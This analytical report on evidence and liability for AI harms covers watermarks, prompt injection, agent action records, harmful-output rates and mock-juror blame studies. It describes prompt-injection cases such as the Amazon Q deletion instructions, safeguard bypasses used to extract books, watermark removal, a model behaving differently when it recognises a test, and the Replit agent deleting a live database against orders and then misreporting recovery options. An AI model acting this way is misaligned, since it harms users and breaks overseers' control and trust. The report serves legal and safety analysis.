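A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Unmarked text should contain favoured words about 50% of the time. If the watermarked model picks them 70% of the time, a 200-word answer has about 140 favoured words, compared with 100 expected by chance. That is more than five standard deviations above the average for unmarked text and almost impossible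 by luck. A 20-word answer has about 14, compared with 10 expected by chance, and one unmarked answer in 17 would have at least that many.

Young and colleagues confirm that text watermarks work poorly on short passages and that paraphrasing can remove them. Watermarks also fail when the model has only one likely next word, as when it recites a memorised article, so a copied newspaper paragraph may carry no mark. Southern (2026) reports in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that Anthropic still plans to watermark Claude's text.

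### Measured detection rates

The best published results come from Google. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested the version of its watermark that Google supplies to partner companies on 10,000 photographs, using 30 ordinary edits such as rotation, brightness changes and added text. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake, the detector found 99.98% of marked images after edits of random strength and 99.72% after edits at full strength. The best rival method found 83.37% at full strength. Google was testing its own product, and the edits did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

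An independent test had much lower detection, mostly because of its timing. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, collected 200 pictures that people had posted on X as made by OpenAI's new image model in the week after its release in April. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark in 36 of them. All 36 were among the 55 posted from 25 April on, when OpenAI seems to have begun marking, so the detection rate for that group was 65%. Some of those 55 may have been made before then. The checker flagged none of 200 real photographs, but a sample that small cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to 1.83%.

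Cropping an image can prevent some systems from recognising it. In a Reuters test reported by GDN Online, Meta's detector recognised all 40 uncropped pictures from Meta's image generator, but missed 55% after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

Watermark detectors occasionally flag unmarked files. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) measured false positive rates between 0.8% and 3.4% for seven research watermarks. Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If half of those files were unmarked, even a 0.1% rate would produce 500 false alarms daily.

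A court can reduce the risk of mistaking a real photograph for an AI image by asking for a second, independent test. Ali ran five detectors on 400 images. Four of the detectors look for signs of AI generation and need no watermark. Of the real photographs, 28% were wrongly flagged by at least one detector, but only 2% by two or more. Two or more detectors caught 91.5% of the AI images.

### What the marks leave out

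Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 6 October 2026. It recognises watermarks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). A positive result is good evidence that one of these companies' systems made or edited the file, but Gowal and colleagues warn that attackers may try to forge a watermark to blame someone else.

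A watermark rarely identifies the person who asked for the file. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding the user's identity in the output so that investigators can trace misuse. Google's partner version of SynthID can hold 136 bits, and giving every person on Earth a unique number takes only 33. But after ordinary edits, it read individual bits correctly 99.59% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would read all 136 correctly in only about 57% of images. Repeating the user's number within the watermark would help, but a misread number could still lead investigators to the wrong person. The scheme would also expose people who use AI for political satire, such as a cartoon of a dictator.

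A less intrusive method is to mark the file with a serial number that the provider can match to the user's account data and chat log, if it kept them. C2PA also allows a generator to list the prompt among a file's inputs, but doesn't require it. Without the prompt, the marks cannot distinguish a picture made for a novel from one made for blackmail. Even with the prompt, they show only what the user wrote, not why.

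A missing mark proves little. The generator may never have added one, the user may have run a model at home with marking switched off, or an edit may have destroyed it. A missing mark also doesn't show that the user removed it to hide something, because many websites strip metadata automatically. People who plan to deceive are more likely to choose a generator without marks, so marks will tend to identify careless users and jokers rather than determined criminals.

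Ali discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gains by claiming that real evidence, such as a genuine recording, is AI-generated. The absence of a watermark does not refute that claim, but a valid signature from a camera would help, subject to the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found.

### A picture's route to a social network

Suppose a shop's customer asks an image generator for a picture of the owner in handcuffs, to amuse a friend. The customer crops the picture in an editing program and posts it on X with a caption that makes clear it is a joke. A stranger takes a screenshot and posts that, claiming that police arrested the owner that morning. Assume the generator adds a manifest and a watermark, and the editing program supports C2PA, which recommends a new manifest whenever someone exports a file.

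| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark | Party the evidence points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Intact | Intact | The generator's company |
| Editor | New manifest that refers to the original | Probably survives a light crop, may not survive a heavy one | The generator's company and the editor's maker |
| Customer's post on X | Gone | Probably survives if it survived the crop | The generator's company; X's records identify the customer's account |
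| Stranger's screenshot and repost | Gone | May survive | The generator's company; X's records identify the stranger's account |

The marks identify the generator's company at every step, but the company had nothing to do with the lie about an arrest, which was in the stranger's caption. No mark on the picture covers that caption. If the owner sues the customer, the most useful evidence will be the original post and its caption. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that the watermark could help find a stored copy of the first manifest, but this would only restore the file's history.

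The result in the third row depends on the social network. Ali found that X had removed all the C2PA data. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five other networks in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them as AI-generated, while Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105).

### Marking duties in Europe and California

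Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as is technically feasible. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems launched on or after that date, and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that providers need not mark content that was in circulation before August. Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes.

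California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The law does not cover text, so a chatbot's written advice about drains needs a mark in Europe but not in California. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data, show it to users and, where feasible, keep it in the file. Camera makers must offer marking from 2028.

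Neither law requires the mark to name the user. Compliance is also uneven. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers after the August deadline and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all of that company's own test images.

### Instructions the user never wrote

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's question and any web pages it reads as one stream of text. Developers train models to ignore commands in outside material, but this training sometimes fails, so the model could still follow the text the stranger hid in the shop's product review.

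The log may then make it look as if the customer asked for the dangerous combination. This can happen if the shop's software adds the reviews to the customer's question, sends everything to the model as one message and saves that message under the customer's name. Labels in the underlying software can add to the confusion. In Anthropic's programming interface, for example, results from a tool that the deployer's software runs go back to the model in a message labelled as the user's. A tag inside the message identifies the tool result, but a log that keeps only the outer label won't show that the text came from a tool.

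In July 2025 an outsider got hidden instructions into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said the attack affected no customer's resources. If it had worked, the deletion commands would have run under the customers' own accounts, so a record of commands alone would have pointed to the customers.

A better record separates what the customer typed, the shop's standing instructions and each outside text, and includes the source and time of each. An expert can then rerun the conversation with and without the review. If the dangerous advice appeared in 90 of 100 runs with the review and in one of 100 without it, the review would be the likely cause.

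Such a record would also expose false excuses. Suspects have long claimed that malware put illegal files on their computers, and a user who deliberately asked for a recipe could similarly blame a hidden instruction. The user might have planted the review, so investigators would still need to find out who posted it. Proof that a stranger planted it would clear an innocent customer but not necessarily the shop, which chose to let its chatbot read strangers' text when the attack was well known.

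### Signed records of an agent's actions

When an agent acts, the record also has to show what it did and who authorised it. A signed action record can list the time of each step, the tool the agent used and the instruction it was following. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so the hashes no longer match if someone later deletes or changes an entry.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, also uses the user's signature. A user who wants an agent to shop unsupervised signs a mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price. A user who approves a purchase in person signs the exact basket and price. A signed spending limit of zero would have strongly supported Sebastian Heyneman's complaint about the sponsorship bill from Davos, while a limit of 30,000 francs would have badly weakened it.

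A signature proves that somebody used a key, but not that the user read the terms. A company that signs its own record can also leave out an embarrassing step before signing, unless an outsider receives each entry as it is made. If a planted instruction fools an agent, the agent will still produce a valid record of the harmful action.

An ordinary record can show that a user did not want the harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

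Lemkin published the exchanges and complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Other developers blamed Lemkin for giving an experimental agent access to live data. Both criticisms are reasonable, and no court had to decide between them. Lemkin's instructions are strong evidence that he did not seek the deletion, though a court could still have made him bear part of the loss for carelessness. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards whether or not it is true.

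## How often harmful output appears when nobody sought it

Lemkin's messages cannot show whether the same instructions would lead to a deletion for one user in ten or one in a million, and that rate affects who should pay. Suppose the shop's chatbot recommends the toxic combination to one in 20 customers who ask an ordinary question about a drain. The shop and the AI company could have found the fault in an afternoon of testing, so the harm is foreseeable and the problem lies in the design. If the combination appears only after a customer spends an evening trying to get it, the customer bears much more of the responsibility.

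The rate of unsought harmful output describes the system and cannot by itself show what a particular user intended. If ordinary questions often produce the dangerous answer, a company will struggle to argue that a customer must have steered the chatbot towards it. Even if they rarely do, the customer may still have asked in good faith.

### Tests on harmless and harmful requests

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. For the Claude Fable 5.1 system card (2026), Anthropic tested the model with single messages in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy, and with longer conversations. It tested the model alone, then with the standing instructions from its consumer app.

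| Test | Model alone | With the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages: harmless replies | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |

The results for harmless requests seem the most relevant to accidental harm, but they count only refusals. If the model answered a harmless question about drains with a recipe for toxic gas, the test would count that as a success because the model did not refuse.

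The instructions also reduced failures on harmful requests by about 90%. A shop that buys access to the bare model and writes poor instructions may therefore have a much higher failure rate than the developer's own app. Anthropic's graders were strict, and many replies they marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) examined harmful replies to harmless prompts in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and the researchers sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. Annotators then rated the severity of the prompt and the reply separately. The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases and more severe in 3.2%, or 40 cases.

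Of those 40 replies, 32 answered prompts that the annotators had rated completely safe. A filter that checked only prompts would have missed all 32. The paper's totals imply that about 396 prompts were safe, so roughly 8% of the safe prompts drew a reply with some harmful content. Of the 32 replies, 29 were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest. These replies show that a model can add harmful detail nobody requested, but the 8% rate does not apply to everyday questions because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover sensitive subjects.

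In a larger comparison, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and collected 41,944 replies. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% of all the prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model. The gap is less surprising because only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts came from a collection of openly harmful instructions. The rest were prompt injections, which may not request anything dangerous.

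Differences between models could matter in court. Of the 509 prompts that led to a harmful reply, 159 did so with only one model and 18 with all seven. If six comparable models handled a request safely, a claimant has some evidence that a safer design was possible, although the company can argue that its rivals' models were less useful. The study cannot measure accidental harm, because it counted a reply as harmful only if the reply complied with a malicious intent.

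### The same request 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much randomness in a model's word choice affects its responses to 313 openly harmful requests. They sent each request to five fairly small downloadable models, once with the randomness off and 10,000 times with it on.

With randomness off, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

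A user who got a harmful answer may therefore have been no cleverer or more determined than one who was refused. But these requests were deliberate, and a request included in the 74% may have succeeded only once in 10,000 tries. The automatic grader could also have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of the requests at least one apparently harmful reply. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, unless it made more mistakes on Llama's replies.

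### Books on request

The effort needed to obtain copyrighted text can vary considerably between products. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to obtain books from four deployed models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied a book's opening words and asked the model to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with this plain request, and in the best runs reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word.

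Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts as Claude and stopped after the first chapter, about 4% of the book.

Even the plain requests were deliberate attempts to obtain a copy. They still differ legally from the requests that needed circumvention, because anyone could have typed them, like the simple prompts for song lyrics in the Munich case. The Claude result, like the output from the New York Times's prompts, is much better evidence of what the model had retained than of what ordinary readers get.

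The experiments cannot show how often copying happens, because the researchers mostly chose books that another model had heavily memorised, according to an earlier study, and selected the settings that extracted the most text. Even so, most of their attempts on eleven books still in copyright yielded 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues discuss two American rulings on AI training and note that in both, the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work.

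### Long conversations and unclear intent

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In October 2025 the company said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which it based on real situations and selected because they were likely to cause failures.

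Anthropic's results in the table also fall sharply, from 99.30% for single messages about suicide and self-harm to 60% for long conversations. In the long conversations, another Claude model played the user, following a persona and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts had written. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one bad reply makes a whole conversation fail. If every reply had an independent 99.30% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 replies would pass 87% of the time. It would take about 73 replies to bring that down to 60%, so the scenarios were probably harder than the single messages, or the replies worsened as the conversations went on. The 60% also has a margin of error of 14 points either way because the sample was small.

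In long tests, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set and sometimes helped before the user's intent was clear.

The length of a conversation is therefore poor evidence that a user was trying to get round safeguards. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours because they are lonely may weaken its safeguards as much as someone who is trying to. A company that has publicly described this problem will also find it hard to argue that the lonely user's experience was unforeseeable.

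Some tests measure whether a model responds to signs of intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole exchange may reveal a harmful intention but typically no single message does. The company reports significant gains over its earlier models. It also tested the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

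These tests score the safety of the reply, not whether the model judged the person correctly. A model could do well by treating every ambiguous user as dangerous, so refusals of harmless requests matter too. OpenAI says such refusals have also fallen. Even a model with excellent scores can misread a particular user, and a court would need that user's chat log to judge how clear the signs were.

### Graders and published results

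Developers often make their tests harder than ordinary use. OpenAI builds its main benchmark from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Both companies also test their models without some of the filters that protect the public product. A claimant who used the failure rates as estimates for ordinary customers would exaggerate the danger.

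Tests may also understate how often real users see harmful replies, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model misbehaved slightly more, including by cooperating with misuse, when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

Automatic graders make many mistakes when harmful replies are rare. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings with those of human annotators. When GPT-5 rated a reply as harmful, it was correct only 23% of the time, and it missed more than half of the harmful content that the annotators found. It often mistook educational explanations for harmful content. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 replies as harmful and the other marked 103. The rate a test reports therefore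 depends partly on whose definition of harm the researchers used.

Companies also decide which figures to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a model update cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65% in real use, but it does not give the rate before the update. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% are both 65% reductions, but a jury would view them very differently. Claimants will need the underlying counts, which a court can order the company to produce.

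### What OpenAI's weekly estimate counts

Hilbert's figure of 0.07% of weekly users showing signs of psychosis or mania comes from the same post, which also estimates that 0.01% of messages show such signs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* converted these shares to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. Hilbert later gives a total of two million messages, or about three for each person affected. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

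These figures describe what users wrote, so they are not rates of harmful output. ChatGPT may have answered few or many of the two million messages badly.

The counts are uncertain. OpenAI says that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some healthy people, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Hilbert argues that every report of AI harm gives a minimum because no system tracks such harms. That is reasonable for injuries, but OpenAI's estimate could be too high or too low.

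### One harmful reply in 20,000

Suppose that an AI system gives a harmful reply to one ordinary prompt in 20,000, and that its users send 10 million ordinary prompts a month. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of harmful replies is:

10,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 500 a month

A user who sends 1,000 prompts a year has about a 5% chance of receiving a harmful reply in that year. If the replies are independent, the company can expect between about 455 and 545 harmful replies in almost every month. The chance of a month with none is less than one in 10²⁰⁰, but the company cannot predict who will receive the next harmful reply.

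Most of the 500 replies may do no damage. If one recipient in 50 follows the bad advice, and one in ten of those who follow it is hurt, the system injures one person a month. The fact that a harmful reply was unlikely does not by itself make the injured person careless.

How much the company is at fault depends partly on what it could have found out. If it ran 20,000 test prompts before release, it had a 37% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all. It would have needed about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A careful company could therefore miss the problem before release. It would have much less excuse after a few months of complaints.

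A court would also have to consider how many ordinary prompts a safeguard would block. Suppose a new filter would stop 400 of the 500 harmful replies but would also refuse one ordinary prompt in 1,000. It would block about 10,000 ordinary prompts a month, or 25 for each harmful reply it stopped. That seems well worth it if the replies contain recipes for toxic gas, but probably not if they contain mild insults.

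Hilbert argues that absolute numbers matter more in law than percentages, and that even one case matters. This is right about whether a victim can sue, since an injured customer does not have to show that anyone else was injured. But in a negligence or design claim, the court must also judge whether the company should have done more, and for that it needs the percentage as well as the total.

### Re-running a disputed prompt

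An expert can estimate the rate for a particular prompt by running it again many times. One or two runs are not enough, because a model that produces a false accusation in 30% of its replies will produce none in two runs about half the time.

Suppose the customer injured by the gas had a long conversation with the chatbot before it gave the dangerous advice, and the shop blames the customer's wording. The expert runs the original conversation and a plain question about a blocked drain 1,000 times each. If the dangerous combination appears 50 times in the first set and 40 times in the second, the wording made little difference. If it appears 300 times in the first set and never in the second, the wording mattered a lot. That would not prove the customer wanted the combination, since an innocent detail might have triggered it.

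Zero dangerous replies in 1,000 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so it does not show that the plain question is safe. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million such questions would produce 30,000 dangerous replies. Angell and colleagues measure rare events by sampling from a version of the model that is more likely to give harmful replies, then weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internals, so for most commercial chatbots the company would have to cooperate.

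Measuring how often a prompt produces harmful output requires its exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that small, innocent changes to a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a prompt that a user reconstructs from memory may give a very misleading rate. The settings matter too, because an expert who turns the randomness off will see only one of the replies the user could have received.

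The expert also needs the same model version, and a product name may not identify it. OpenAI notes that its published scores for earlier models can come from later versions than the ones it launched. The deployer's hidden instructions have to match as well, because the results in Anthropic's long conversations were 60% without the app's instructions and 94% with them. If the chatbot used remembered conversations or web pages, the expert needs copies of those from the day of the incident. Without them, a safe result may mean only that the expert tested a different situation.

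Companies also retire models, sometimes before a claimant has found a lawyer. Ahmed and colleagues finished their experiments in mid-September 2025, and by 29 November Anthropic's app no longer offered the version of Claude they had tested. Testing a newer model is a poor substitute because the company may have fixed the fault. The claimant's lawyers should ask the company early to preserve the old version, its settings and its filters, and seek a court order if it refuses. Downloadable models are easier to test because anyone who kept the file can run the same version years later.

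## How mock jurors divide blame

An expert who reruns a prompt 1,000 times can tell a jury how often it produces a dangerous answer, but jurors have no formula for converting that rate into the percentages of fault they must assign to the victim, the user and the company. Most of the evidence on how they choose those percentages comes from experiments in which people read a short story and assign blame.

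### Earlier studies of blame

Researchers first asked whether people blame the machine, and got conflicting answers. In 2018 Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti gave participants accounts based on real AI failures. When an account described a moral violation, participants saw more wrong in the AI, but not in the organisation, programmers or users. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. A year later Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about therapy that had ended badly, and found that they blamed AI and human therapists to a fairly similar degree.

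In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. In 2023 Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expect developers to pay more.

Consumers seem reluctant to blame customers for a chatbot's mistakes. YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information, and 54% chose the company using it, 26% the chatbot's developer and 3% the customers. Jurors may be harder on the injured person. Valerie Hans reported in 2000 that the American jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of individuals who sued companies.

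### Four accidents

Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiment on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. The final sample was 199 Americans, who each judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and Z Inc., which had developed and deployed the AI system.

| Story | What the user did | What the victim did | What the AI system did |
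|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | Cloned an influencer's voice pleading for rescue and posted the recordings on a fan forum | Her husband paid an unknown scammer without phoning her | Made one of several recordings, perhaps not the one the scammer played |
| Weight-loss plan | Passed on an AI diet plan with its warning, and suggested fasting as well | Ignored the warning despite a kidney condition, and fasted | Wrote a safe plan and advised people with kidney problems to see a doctor |
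| Leaked manuscript | Uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to get feedback | Emailed the novel as an ordinary file, forgetting the publisher's advice | Learned the text in training and reproduced long excerpts for strangers |
| Data loss | Asked the AI to fix a slow website, without mentioning a neighbour's data on the same server | Set up the shared server and ignored advice to make backups | Deleted the neighbour's records without asking |

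In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how fault translates into money and divided the fault again.

### The model of blame

The experiment used a model of blame that the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe published in 2014. In this model, people judging a harm consider whether somebody caused it, and then whether that person meant to. If the harm was intentional, blame depends on the person's reasons, and if not, on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and able to.

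Nguyen and colleagues turned this into a ranking of fault. Parties that did not cause the harm rank lowest, and parties that caused it on purpose rank highest. Parties that caused it unintentionally fall in between, and they rank higher if they had an obligation or the capacity to prevent it, and higher still if they had both. In the kidnapping story, the fan had both, because the forum's rules banned fake recordings of real people and he could have kept his to himself. The influencer's husband could have phoned her but had no special obligation, so the ranking predicts more fault for the fan.

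Participants answered yes-or-no questions about these factors before dividing the fault. In the second round, the party the model ranked higher received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled each participant's percentages at random. The model was much worse at predicting amounts. When the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffling. A lawyer could therefore use the model to guess which party a jury will blame more, but not what percentage of the fault each will receive.

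### Where the AI system's share went

Among the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI system more often when the company had helped to cause the loss. They gave it some fault in about 40% of judgments on the manuscript and 37% on the lost data, but in 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet.

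One participant gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted business records "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company none. Another gave it 35%, pointing out that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it. People who thought the AI systems they use daily could plan or have feelings were barely more likely to blame the one in the story.

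In the first round, three participants assigned the same shares of fault for the leaked manuscript, with 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then did different things with the AI system's 15%. The last two columns apply their percentages to the $100,000 loss, assuming the user has no money.

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
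|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

P167 gave all 15% to the company. Nguyen and colleagues use this as their absolute reference and count any noticeable shift of blame to the victim or user as "blame leakage". Blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, going to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17.

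P099 kept the other three parties in their original proportions. Dividing each share by 0.85 turns 10, 40 and 35 into about 12, 47 and 41. This is not leakage under the proportional count, because P099 did not raise any party's blame relative to the others. P033's judgment showed leakage by either count, since the victim's share rose by 15 points and the company's fell by ten. By the proportional count, 26 of 95 judgments (27%) showed leakage. That count leaves out two judgments that had put all the fault on the AI system.

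Which count is right depends on how the law should treat a machine's share of fault. If a deployer should answer for its AI system's whole share, as an employer does for an employee's, the absolute count is right. The second count fits better if the machine's share is split among the others in proportion to their fault, as American law usually does with a share that can't be collected. The 27% is better evidence that jurors turn against users and victims, because the 73% includes people who only kept the proportions they started with.

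Both percentages cover only the judgments that blamed the AI system. Out of all 389 usable judgments, blame leaked in about 18% by the absolute count and 7% by the proportional one. The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault twice without hearing the legal rule, so some jurors may have changed their answers anyway.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, on mistakes in bank lending. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This happened even when they imagined being the human themselves. The researchers attribute the difference to participants' belief that an AI system has less freedom to act. Bank employees have duties that ordinary chatbot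 users lack, so the effect on users could be smaller.

### Learning who pays

In the last round of the Nguyen experiment, some participants learned comparative fault and several liability, under which payments change gradually with each percentage point of fault. The others learned one rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability. Everyone had a calculator that showed the payments as they typed. The researchers expected some participants to adjust the fault percentages so that the victim would get more money.

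Among mock jurors who learned a rule with a cut-off, only ten of 258 judgments (3.9%) moved from one side of it to the other, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, three of 131 (2.3%) would have crossed. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they made an outcome on the victim's side of the cut-off 3.9 percentage points more likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

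Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50%, which would have barred any payment, to 49%, and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole award. That participant now assumed that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript was safe, which the story did not mention. None of the participants who explained such a change acknowledged the payment rule.

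The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For joint liability with a 51% threshold, the estimate was 6.8 points and the margin ran up to 14.9. In the test of contributory negligence, only 23% of judgments initially put the victim's fault at 1% to 20%, the range in which the researchers thought a participant might lower it to zero. Real verdicts give more reason for concern. Eli Best and John Donohue found in 2012 that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states that bar victims with at least 51% from recovering damages than in states without a bar. Other differences between the states could explain that result.

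### An exception for generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon have kept that rule for some environmental harms. The researchers argue that it would protect victims when jurors shift the AI system's share of fault to a user who cannot pay. They add that their participants rarely changed how they divided fault to suit the payment rules, so real jurors are unlikely to find an innocent company negligent.

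One objection is that a company with very little fault could have to pay for harm caused mostly by a careless user. If a jury assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 85% to the user and 5% to the company, the company could owe $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. The researchers accept that this cost could slow small developers, but think stronger incentives for safety justify it. Colorado has chosen to divide liability between developers and deployers in proportion to fault in one class of discrimination claims.

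The evidence that jurors would not abuse the exception is also thin. The researchers did not tell participants whether the user could pay, whereas jurors in a courtroom may see a penniless user next to a large company. The exception would not restore money that the victim loses when jurors move the AI system's share to the victim, as P033's $75,000 shows. It also covers only unintentional acts, so it would not help the neighbour whom the shop's customer poisoned on purpose.

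### Experiments that vary what the user wanted

That restriction reflects the stories, which all describe unintentional torts. The fan in the kidnapping story wanted the fake recordings but didn't know about the scam. Participants could not assign fault to the scammer, who did want the harm. Everyone who judged a given story also read the same facts about the user, so the experiment cannot show how proof of a user's intent shifts blame.

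In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a malicious user ordered the system to break into the bank, and the developer had released it even though tests had found that it could suggest such attacks. In the other, the user asked it only to get money quickly and went shopping, the AI system decided to hack the bank, and the developer had not tested it properly. About 80 people read each version and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

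| Party | Blame when the user ordered the hack | Blame when the user asked only for money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

Participants rated the user's blame 51 points higher when the user ordered the hack than when the user meant no harm, while the small difference for the developer was not statistically significant. The user's malice apparently did little to excuse a careless developer. But participants rated each party separately, and a jury's percentages must add up to 100. If we leave out the AI system and convert the average ratings into shares, the developer's share is 69% when the user meant no harm and 47% when the user ordered the hack. Nobody in the study divided a total, but the conversion shows how a company could pay less because of a user's malice even if jurors thought no better of the company.

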